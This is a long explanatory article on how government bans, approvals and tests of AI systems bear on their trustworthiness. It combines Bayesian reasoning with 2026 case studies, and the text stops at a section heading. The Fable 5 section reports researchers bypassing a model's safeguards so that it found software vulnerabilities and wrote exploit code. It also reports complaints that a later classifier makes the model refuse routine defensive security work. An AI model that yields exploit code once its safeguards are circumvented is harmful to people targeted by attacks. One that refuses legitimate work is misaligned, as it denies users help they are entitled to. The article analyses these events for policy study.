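# What government bans and approvals tell the public about AI trustworthiness

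## What official bans and approvals of AI systems decide

Governments have many ways to control which artificial intelligence (AI) systems people may sell, buy or use. A data-protection authority can order a chatbot company to stop handling residents' personal data. A defence ministry can refuse to deal with a developer, and a health regulator can let hospitals buy software that reads scans. News reports shorten all of these decisions to "banned" or "approved", and readers may reasonably wonder whether to trust the system less or more as a result.

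Official decisions to ban or approve an AI system are usually narrower than the headlines suggest, so what the public can learn from them about the system's trustworthiness depends on what the officials decided. For example, a ban over a privacy policy gives the public very different information about the product than a ban over a car crash.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have toward a system, whereas its trustworthiness is how well it does what it should without causing harm, whatever anyone believes about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction for trust between people, and adds that we rarely trust anyone completely. Usually, A trusts B to do X. For example, someone may trust a chatbot to correct the grammar of a letter but not want it to keep a copy of their medical records.

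Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep to a particular "contract", such as being accurate or protecting privacy, and that any discussion of trust has to name the contract. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls the full set of contracts the system's "trustworthiness profile". A government that bans or approves a system on privacy grounds has looked at only one contract in that profile.

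Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual trustworthiness. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) describes two failures of calibration, overtrust, when users put unwarranted confidence in a system, and undertrust, when they reject a safe and reliable one. Both can cause harm, as when a patient believes a bad diagnostic tool or ignores a good one.

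*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts that in research on people who operate industrial machinery, where the idea of calibration originated, trust must also be *caused* by the system's trustworthiness to count as warranted. Researchers test for this by making the system better or worse and watching whether people's reliance follows. We can apply the same test to a government by asking whether officials would have decided differently if the model had behaved differently and everything else had stayed the same. If they would have banned it anyway, people who trust it less after the ban may end up at the right level of trust, but only by luck.

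People have good reason to want outside help in judging an AI system, because using it teaches them less than one might expect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged an AI's verdicts on 15 pictures of skin lesions. Their trust did not move closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases. Only a warning beforehand about the model's weaknesses reliably helped, and only with judgements of single cases. Fifteen cases is not many, and the participants never saw the correct diagnoses, but someone checking a mole at home with a phone app doesn't see the correct diagnosis either. An authority that can demand documents or run tests might know things about a system that a user never will.

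### Whom each decision binds, and what it settles

Governments use at least nine instruments on AI systems, and the public gets to see the reasoning behind only some of them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Question the officials answer | Evidence they need | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Government bodies, sometimes contractors | Does this supplier put government systems or work at risk? | Often ownership, jurisdiction and data flows | Usually a short statement |
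| Data-protection order | The company handling the data | Does the company obey privacy law? | Privacy policy, company's answers, data location | Often in full |
| Export control | The exporter | Would foreign access harm national security? | Technical and intelligence judgements | Yes for general rules, no for private letters |
| Suspended permit | The permit holder | Is this operation safe enough to continue? | Crashes, incident records, company's disclosures | Usually in summary |
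| Market authorisation (medical devices) | The manufacturer | Does the device do its stated job safely? | Performance data, sometimes clinical trials | In summary |
| Conformity assessment | The provider | Does the system meet the legal requirements for its category? | Technical file, quality management | A declaration, without the file |
| Security authorisation | The agency and its supplier | Is the information-security risk acceptable? | Security controls and audits | The result, without the file |
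| Registration before release | Providers of public services | Does the service meet the state's security and content rules? | Self-assessment, test questions, data records | Mostly a list of names |
| Voluntary pre-release testing | Nobody | Does the model have dangerous abilities or weak safeguards? | Access to the model | Varies |

A procurement ban stops government bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using a product. It does not bind the public. In the United States, it can be a binding operational directive, an order from the Department of Homeland Security that federal executive agencies must follow to protect their information systems. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt. In 2017, *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find any security software from the Russian company Kaspersky, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days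 to begin removing it. The directive made no finding about home computers, and American households could go on buying the software until 2024, when the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling it in the country.

Many procurement bans depend on who made the product. A clear example is *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a US defence law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. It requires the Pentagon to remove any AI, including successor models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer. The requirement doesn't depend on test results, and a future DeepSeek model with a spotless record would also be banned, so the ban fails the "would they have decided differently?" test more or less by design. The law also lets the Secretary of Defense waive the ban for research, counterterrorism or "mission critical functions",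 which suggests that Congress didn't think the models were useless.

Other bans depend on where the data go. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* keeps the company's apps and websites off public servants' devices in that Australian state. It exempts open-source models that a public body runs on its own systems, with the code open to inspection and safeguards in place, so the same model could be banned in the company's app but allowed on a government server. At the federal level, the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, Australia's protective security rules, lists bans on DeepSeek, Kaspersky and TikTok alongside a fairly routine order to patch Cisco networking equipment.

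Governments also exclude AI systems for reasons unrelated to data or foreign ownership. In September 2026 a US appeals court let the Pentagon continue to exclude the American developer Anthropic. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the court accepted that the models' built-in restrictions and an unresolved contract dispute could make them unreliable for military operations. Those concerns give someone who wants help with a tax form little reason to trust the models less.

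Data-protection orders bind the company, and they are often the best documented of the official decisions on AI. European privacy law lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, and Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against DeepSeek two days after sending its first questions. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) sets out the grounds article by article, in Italian and English, including a privacy policy that existed only in English, no clear legal basis for each use of data, storage in China and no representative in the EU. The Garante could reach these findings from the policy, the company's reply and a check of the app stores, without testing the model. A reader therefore learns a good deal about privacy but nothing about whether the chatbot's answers are true. The remedy tends to address the same problems as the order.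 In South Korea, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported, the app became available again after the company revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version.

Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, sometimes including foreigners already inside the country. The US Commerce Department publishes its general rules, but it can also write privately to a single company to require a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the law behind these "is-informed" letters as the likely basis for the June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. The government did not publish or explain that order. Export controls are also an ambiguous sign of quality. Officials often restrict a chip or a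 model because it works well enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they may instead worry that its safeguards fail. When an order is unpublished, the public can't tell which reason applies.

A suspended permit is closer to what most people imagine when they hear that the government has banned something as unsafe. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department's reasons included the safety of the cars and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension was a response to behaviour, since Cruise would presumably have kept its permits if there had been no crash and it had been frank about its cars. It applied only to Cruise and only in California.

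Manufacturers normally can't sell medical devices, including AI software, until a regulator authorises them. In the United States, most such software is cleared after the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration that it is substantially equivalent to a product already legally on sale. The clearance is for an intended use, so a program's clearance to flag possible brain bleeds on CT scans doesn't show how well it would do on chest X-rays. For the intended use, though, the regulator does look at whether the program works.

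Conformity assessment is a check that a product meets the legal requirements for its category. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that sorts job applications, must have it assessed against rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy before selling it. For most categories, the provider does the assessment itself. Certification, by contrast, is a third party's statement that a product or firm met a stated standard. A buyer who sees the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, may well not notice the difference.

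Before a US agency runs a system, a senior official has to authorise it and accept any remaining security risk on the agency's behalf. The official reviews documents on matters such as who can log in, how the supplier encrypts data and what happens after a break-in, so they could still authorise a chatbot that invents court cases.

In China, a company must file a security assessment with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion. The assessment is partly political, because the rules require the service to uphold "core socialist values". For a user who wants a frank answer about Chinese politics, approval is therefore a reason to trust the system less on that subject.

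Voluntary pre-release testing, the last of the nine, is not binding. A developer gives a government evaluator early access to a model. In the United States, the evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer may release the model whatever the testers find, so "tested by the government" does not mean that the government approved it. But the testers do examine the model itself, which several of the binding instruments don't require.

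Hardly any of these officials ask whether a system is trustworthy in general. The nearest exceptions come from the same defence act that excludes DeepSeek by name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 6603 calls for standards for testing AI on common uses in classified settings. It lists nine qualities to evaluate, including performance, safety, fairness and, last, trustworthiness. Section 1533 has a Pentagon team write a framework for assessing models' performance and security. Both sections serve officials who are choosing tools for their own work, and the public will probably see few of the results.

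### Decisions as signals

A narrow decision can still be evidence about something wider. A signal, in the broad sense, is an observable act or fact that is more likely if one thing is true than if another is. A ban is a signal in this sense if bad systems are more likely to be banned than good ones, even if the ban is not meant as a message to anyone. Economists often use the word more strictly, for an action that a party takes to reveal its true type, and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) applies that sense to labels on AI models.

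A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. For example, someone who has just heard of a new chatbot might put the chance that it mishandles personal data at 30%, based on what they know of other apps. If news of a data-protection order raises their estimate to 60%, that is their posterior, and it becomes their prior for the next piece of news.

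How much an official order should change a person's estimate depends on the claim. An order on another matter might barely change the estimate of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, or might raise it a little, since a company that is careless with one duty may be careless with others. People also have reason to doubt the other statements of a company that misleads a regulator, as California's regulator accused Cruise of doing. How much the estimate should rise depends on how often officials would also have acted against a careful company.

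## How far one decision should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns that comparison into a number. It is easiest to use with odds instead of percentages. A 20% chance that a system is risky is the same thing as odds of 1 to 4, one risky system for every four safe ones. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the decision if the system is risky, divided by its probability if the system is safe. If officials are twice as likely to ban a risky system as a safe one, a ban has a ratio of 2. It raises the odds that the system is risky from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. If they are equally likely to ban both kinds, the ratio is 1 and a ban carries no information. An approval normally has a ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds.

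"Risky" here means that the system would fail on whatever the officials examined, such as privacy or crashes. Real systems vary in how risky they are, but two categories are enough to show how the rule works.

### Three regulators

If a regulator reviews 1,000 AI systems and 200 of them are risky, someone who knows nothing else about one of these systems should put the chance that it is risky at 20%.

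If 200 of 1,000 AI systems are risky, a cautious regulator that bans 95% of the risky systems and 40% of the safe ones will ban 190 risky systems and 320 safe ones. A ban therefore raises the probability that a system is risky from 20% to 37%, so the system is still more likely to be safe. An approval lowers the probability to 2%, because only 10 of the 490 approved systems are risky.

If 200 of 1,000 AI systems are risky, a lenient regulator that bans 40% of the risky systems and 2% of the safe ones will ban 80 risky systems and 16 safe ones. A ban from this regulator raises the probability that a system is risky from 20% to 83%. The regulator also approves 120 risky systems and 784 safe ones, so its approval lowers the probability only to 13%.

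A regulator might instead ban 30% of the risky systems and 30% of the safe ones, for example because it bans everything from one country and the country has nothing to do with the risk. Its 300 bans include 60 risky systems, which is 20% again. The regulator may have good reasons for its bans, but they aren't reasons to think the systems are risky.

| Regulator | Risky systems it bans | Safe systems it bans | Likelihood ratio of a ban | Chance of risk after a ban | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance of risk after an approval |
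|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 37% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% | 0.61 | 13% |
| Bans for unrelated reasons | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |

Regulators can restrict a safe system (a false alarm) or let a risky one through (a miss). The false-alarm rate limits how much anyone can learn from a ban, and the miss rate limits how much they can learn from an approval. If a regulator bans 40% of safe systems, a ban can multiply the odds that a system is risky by at most 2.5 (100% / 40%), even if the regulator bans every risky one. If it misses 60% of risky systems, an approval can cut those odds by at most 40%.

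People therefore learn more from a cautious regulator's approvals than from its bans, and more from a lenient regulator's bans than from its approvals. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is similar: the noise means very little, but the silence is reassuring. (In percentage points the cautious regulator's two decisions look about equal, 17 up and 18 down. The odds show the difference, since a ban multiplies them by 2.4 and an approval divides them by 12.)

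What someone should believe after a ban depends as much on their prior belief as on the regulator. If the cautious regulator bans a chatbot, someone who had put the risk at 5% should now put it at 11%, while someone who had put it at 50% should now put it at 70%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same ban and still disagree about the risk.

### Why regulators lean one way

Researchers know most about this from drug regulation, particularly from the work of Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting consumers, because a good reputation brings it public support, wider powers from politicians and better staff. In the model, approval is nearly irreversible. Waiting brings more evidence, but the regulator learns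 less with each extra month. It therefore approves a drug only when what it gains from approval exceeds both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of waiting. A drug whose benefits already outweigh its dangers may still have to wait, so the lack of FDA approval so far is weak evidence that a drug is dangerous.

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA, describes this reputation as both the main source of the agency's power and a constraint on it. He told the Harvard Gazette that the most vivid event in building it was FDA officer Frances Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the US market. In Europe and Australia, thousands of children whose mothers took the drug had birth defects.

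Journalists can find the victims of a miss more easily than those of a false alarm, who die of a disease they already had. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* gives an example of each. The painkiller Vioxx was a miss. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist linked it to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. The late arrival of some beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, was a false alarm that by one critic's estimate led to over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that nobody has confirmed this figure with rigorous statistics.

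Politicians respond to the mistakes they can see. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Curse of Too Much Caution* quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, though hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count. The institute campaigns for less regulation, so it had a motive to choose that quotation. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, also conclude that the FDA gives far too much weight to the harm it might do by approving a drug rather than holding one back, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. Some false alarms never become decisions because, as Carpenter notes, companies develop fewer drugs, and more slowly, when the agency becomes stricter.

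The FDA's approval is so useful because the agency leans toward caution. Rasmusen's (2015) *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of two books on why people obey the law, suggests that drug law would still largely work if the FDA let companies sell every drug and only put a seal on the ones with proof of safety and effectiveness. Doctors and patients would act on the seal.

Regulators don't always lean towards caution, though, and an agency that wants a reputation for punctuality can be hasty. Patients can organise, as people with AIDS did, and make delay politically damaging. Congress has also given the FDA deadlines, which since 1997 have been ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker of new drugs that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They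 found that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs.

How much we can learn from an approval may also depend on who applied for it. In Carpenter's model, companies that submit many products get quicker and likelier approvals even when their safety record is below average, because the regulator is less uncertain about them. But in Carpenter and Ting's model, large firms get more bad products approved after short testing and fewer after long testing, and FDA records gave some support to the long-testing result. This is a reason not to treat an AI approval for a giant company as automatically stronger evidence of trustworthiness than the same approval for a start-up.

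AI regulators are often in the opposite position to the FDA. A new drug stays off the market until officials approve it, so few people notice its absence. A chatbot usually reaches millions of users before any official looks at it, and if a regulator then blocks it, the users notice the same day. A false alarm is therefore very visible, while a miss, such as failing to catch a slow leak of personal data, might never come to light. A data-protection authority would probably hesitate before blocking a popular app. A defence ministry has much less reason to hesitate, because hardly anyone outside notices which software it doesn't buy. This is an inference from the drug research, not a measurement of AI regulators, but it suggests that the same country can have both a lenient regulator and a cautious one, and that their bans deserve different weights.

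### Authorities with other aims

Cautious and lenient regulators both care about risk but fear different mistakes. Governments also want to protect their own industries and win wars and elections. A trade ministry might restrict a rival country's chatbot to gain leverage during tariff talks, and a minister facing an election might ban an app that voters already dislike.

Economists have a model for how much a listener can learn in such cases. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, consider a well-informed speaker whose aims differ from those of the listener. Their speaker's words are "cheap talk", meaning that they cost the speaker nothing and the listener can't check them. They show that the speaker will, in effect, only reveal which band the truth lies in. The further apart the two parties' aims are, the fewer and wider the bands can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021),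 in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

Suppose an authority knows how risky a system is on a scale from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and the authority wants the public to act as if the risk were 10 points higher than it is. It can't get people to believe an exact figure, because if they took its figures at face value, it would add 10 to each. Once they realised this, they would subtract 10, and it would have to add more.

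But the authority can credibly say "low" or "high", with the line at 30. People who hear "low" will act as if the risk were 15, the middle of that band, and people who hear "high" will act as if it were 65. If the true risk is exactly 30, the authority would like people to act on 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It does better by saying "low" when the risk is below 30 and "high" when the risk is above 30, so it has no reason to lie about the band.

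If the authority wanted to exaggerate the risk by only 5 points, it could use three bands: 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its statements would carry no information. The narrowest band is always at the safe end. An authority that tends to exaggerate can still be fairly precise when it reassures people, because reassurance goes against its interest.

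A ban is somewhat more credible than a statement alone, because officials who impose one may have to give up a useful tool or defend the decision in court. But the company and its customers usually bear most of the burden, and officials lose almost nothing by writing "unacceptable risk" in a press release.

Suppose the lenient regulator, whose bans raised the probability of risk from 20% to 83%, adopts a trade policy. It now also bans one in five of the systems it would otherwise have approved, whether or not they are risky. In total, it bans 52% of risky systems and about 22% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a ban falls from 20 to 2.4, so a ban raises the probability of risk only to 38%, even though officials look for risk as carefully as before. An approval still lowers the probability to 13%, because the trade policy removes the same share of the risky and safe systems that would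 otherwise have been approved.

Favouritism makes approvals weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose the cautious regulator approves one in ten of the systems it would otherwise have banned, because the developer is a national champion or a friend of the minister. The chance that an approved system is risky then rises from 2% to 5%, which is still low but more than double.

In Rasmusen's example, chicken producers want officials to warn people off cholesterol, while beef producers want officials to call it harmless. Anyone who believes the advice only reflects which lobby won will learn nothing about cholesterol from it. Rasmusen adds that a government has limited credibility and loses some each time people discover that one of its claims was false.

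US politicians have recently become more involved in the testing of AI models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House from CAISI, the testing agency that the government had already renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had already invited to help run the agency. The plan may simply be meant to improve coordination, and it doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result. But testers who answer to the people in charge of AI policy have more reasons to skew results, and the public can't easily see whether they do.

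### What it means that nobody has banned a system

The lack of a ban is weak evidence that an AI system is safe when regulators have examined few systems, though people may take it as a good sign. Most AI systems on the market have never been the subject of any official decision. Suppose the cautious regulator examines 50 of the 1,000 systems, picked at random. About 10 of these are risky and 40 are safe, and it bans nine or ten of the risky ones and 16 of the safe ones. About 190 of the roughly 974 systems that haven't been banned are risky, so the probability that one of them is risky is 19.5%, down from 20%. That probability would be 14% if the regulator examined half of the systems and 2% if it examined all of them.

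Officials choose which systems to examine by following up complaints, leaks and accidents rather than at random. Suppose they examine 60 of the 200 risky systems but only 40 of the 800 safe ones. A ban then raises the probability of risk to 78%, compared with 37% when the same regulator examines everything, because the examined systems were already more likely to be risky. The absence of a ban lowers the probability from 20% to 15%, which is some reassurance but much less than an approval would give.

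Independent examination of AI systems seems to be rare. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Even when governments test AI systems, the public may not know which systems they tested or what counted as passing. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, it did not disclose the document, its measures or when companies would start using it. More than a month later the White House still had not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Someone who sees a new American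 model on sale therefore can't tell whether government testers were satisfied with it, worried about it or never saw it.

### Decisions about one risk

Every number so far concerns the risk that the officials examined. The voluntary US framework, for instance, covers hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). A model that is bad at hacking may still invent legal cases or store people's medical questions.

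Chemistry testing is just as narrow. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI built with the US testing centre. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale has tried it on roughly 30 leading models. The models typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. They usually answered even the questions they recognised as having a possible harmful use. A high score is ambiguous because a student wants accurate chemistry answers, but the same accuracy may alarm a weapons inspector. Neither can learn much about privacy from the score.

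A decision about one risk can still shift the estimate of another if the two tend to occur together, but the shift is usually small. The reader in the previous section raised their estimate that a chatbot mishandles personal data from 30% to 60% after a data-protection order. Suppose that 27% of chatbots that mishandle data also give dangerous medical advice, compared with 17% of the others. The reader should then put the chance of dangerous medical advice at 20% before the order and 23% after it. Even if the order made them certain that the chatbot mishandles data, their estimate would rise only to 27%.

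A ban would be stronger evidence that an AI is untrustworthy if officials had caught the company lying, and weaker if the fault were a missing translation of the privacy policy.

### Doing without the error rates

The percentages above are made up. No government publishes figures such as the share of safe systems it bans, and none could know them without first knowing which systems were really safe. A reader might object that Bayes' rule just makes a guess look respectable.

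A news story about a ban can't justify a precise estimate, such as a 37% risk, but a rough idea of how often the regulator bans safe and unsafe systems is often enough. In many cases we can roughly judge whether it would have banned a safe system too, and the direction in which it leans matters more than exactly how far. Someone who treats every ban as proof of danger is also guessing, because they assume that regulators almost never ban safe systems, and that is a worse guess.

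The prior and the share of examined systems that an authority bans are enough to limit how far one decision should change a belief, however skilled the officials are. If the prior probability that a system is risky is 20%, about 200 of every 1,000 systems examined are risky. If the authority bans 500 of the 1,000, at most 200 of those bans can be right, so a ban can't raise the probability above 40%. If it bans only 50, at least 150 risky systems must be among the 950 it approves, so an approval can't lower the probability below about 16%.

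A regulator's track record can tell people more than one decision. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models users, developers and regulators as players in a game, where strict regulators spend resources to catch unsafe developers and lenient ones don't. If regulators' reputations are public, users can choose to trust an AI system only when its regulator has a good reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites an earlier result from this research that safe development required users to base their trust on how effective regulators were. It considers investigative journalists and other commentators as possible sources of that information. These simple models give each player only two choices and don't show that real people behave this way, but they make clear that an authority's record has to be public for users to act on it.

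A regulator's record can be misleading, however, as drug regulation shows. After an approval, millions of people take the drug, and if it is harmful, the harm eventually shows up in hospitals. After a refusal, nobody takes the drug, so there is no evidence that the refusal was wrong unless patients in another country are taking it. A cautious regulator's visible record therefore includes its few mistaken approvals but almost none of its many mistaken refusals, which makes its bans look more reliable than they are.

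Published reasons can partly replace the error rates, because they let people judge the evidence rather than the officials' reliability. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so the informed party can withhold it but not lie. An authority that publishes its test results moves from cheap talk towards verifiable information. When the Italian privacy regulator said that DeepSeek's privacy policy existed only in English, anyone could check. Reasons that refer to secret intelligence leave readers with only the authority's word.

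A law can also benefit the public by making companies produce evidence. In the model in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009), a company runs more tests when a regulator has a higher standard than the company's and the power to refuse approval. Users then know more about the product and use it more, even if the regulation hardly improves its safety. In practice, the public gets this benefit only if the results reach users, as they do on a drug's label, and not if only the government and the developer see them.

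Reversals are also informative, but their absence is not very reassuring. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, notes that the FDA office that approves new drugs also had authority over them once they were on sale, and had the least reason to revisit its own decisions. In 1963 an FDA reviewer, John Nestor, told Congress that questioning past decisions was more or less taboo. As of September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 studies they had promised to do after approval. Carpenter admits that it is hard to prove that reputation caused the reluctance, but an approval that has stood for ten years may have lasted because nobody wanted to re-examine it.

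When officials reverse a decision, the weight the original deserves depends mostly on what changed beforehand. If a regulator lifts a ban after the company has fixed the fault, the fault was probably the reason for the ban, and the ban was good evidence about it. If the regulator lifts the ban after a trade deal, with the product unchanged, the ban deserves less weight as evidence.

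## What recent restrictions revealed about the systems restricted

The public rarely finds out whether officials were right to restrict an AI system, but three American restrictions from 2026 are exceptions. In one, the company published its own tests. In another, two courts examined the government's reasons. In the third, the failures happened on public roads. For each, we can compare what a reader could have inferred on the day of the restriction with what came out later.

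### The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, has strong safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both versions from foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

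The order didn't cover the Americans who lost access, though they might reasonably have concluded that their government thought the model too dangerous for them.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so its earlier return would make sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the model.

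The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic accepts that this happened, so the order responded to a real fault. The two sides disagree about how much the fault mattered and how the company behaved when officials phoned.

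The administration's side comes largely from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which quotes an unnamed senior official. Officials at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging with them more deeply. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would be serious, since Anthropic had deliberately withheld those abilities from the general public. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

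If the official is right, the order was partly a response to how the company handled a few phone calls. It is reasonable to care how quickly a company reacts to a warning, because that will matter in the next emergency. But a more cooperative company with the same model might have avoided the order, and the public could not tell how much the order was based on the model and how much on the company's handling of the calls.

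To answer the question of how severe the bypass was, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. It found that three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tried, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single vulnerability. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smallest models Anthropic sells. If these results are right, the bypass gave a foreign hacker nothing they couldn't have got from a Chinese model.

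Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, with a flagship product off the market and a public share sale in preparation. It also chose which tests to run and report. But it named the models, and Amazon, which knew what its own researchers had done, could have contradicted it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* calls it an oddity of the decision that the abilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Cybersecurity Dive notes that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts had made the same argument as Anthropic. This is decent evidence that the bypass was minor, though it doesn't rule out that officials had seen something worse.

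News that somebody has got past a model's safeguards is weak evidence against that model, because somebody gets past nearly all of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives two examples. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours, at least in short conversations, as Anthropic disclosed when it released the model. How dangerous a bypass is depends on how much it lets people do that they couldn't do already. CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, judged that the exact severity of the Fable 5 bypass remained contested and that the government had no standing process for settling the matter.

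The government had researchers who could have settled the question at CAISI, which belongs to the same department that issued the order. Anthropic reports that they tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The summaries on the update page of NIST, CAISI's parent body, name several Chinese models that CAISI has assessed, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two from Z.ai, but not Fable 5. So the public knows what government testers thought of the restricted model mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes it.

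Outside assessments fill only part of the gap. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's technical report on the two models with four of its earlier reports and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but the reviewers did not test the models. Anthropic later made independent checking harder. In September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company declined to submit its next model to the British institute before release, although it gave similar American organisations access.

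The way the order ended doesn't show what it was for, because the same announcement included both a repair and something like a deal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued existing work, and outsiders can't tell which, if any, the withdrawal depended on.

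Anthropic expected its repair, a new classifier, to block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CyberScoop reports that some security professionals were already complaining that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work. The restriction therefore probably made the model a little safer to offer to the public, but also a little more annoying for everyone to use.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The department had withdrawn an export control, which means only that officials no longer object to foreigners having access, not that they certified Fable 5 as safe. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the withdrawal but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the same bureau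 had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

Just Security suggested that, to end the speculation, the Commerce Department could have published the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely it was that other AI models had similar weaknesses. Most of what we know about these came from Anthropic or from anonymous officials. Without this information from the department, some people suspected the government had a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk less than four months earlier.

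### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

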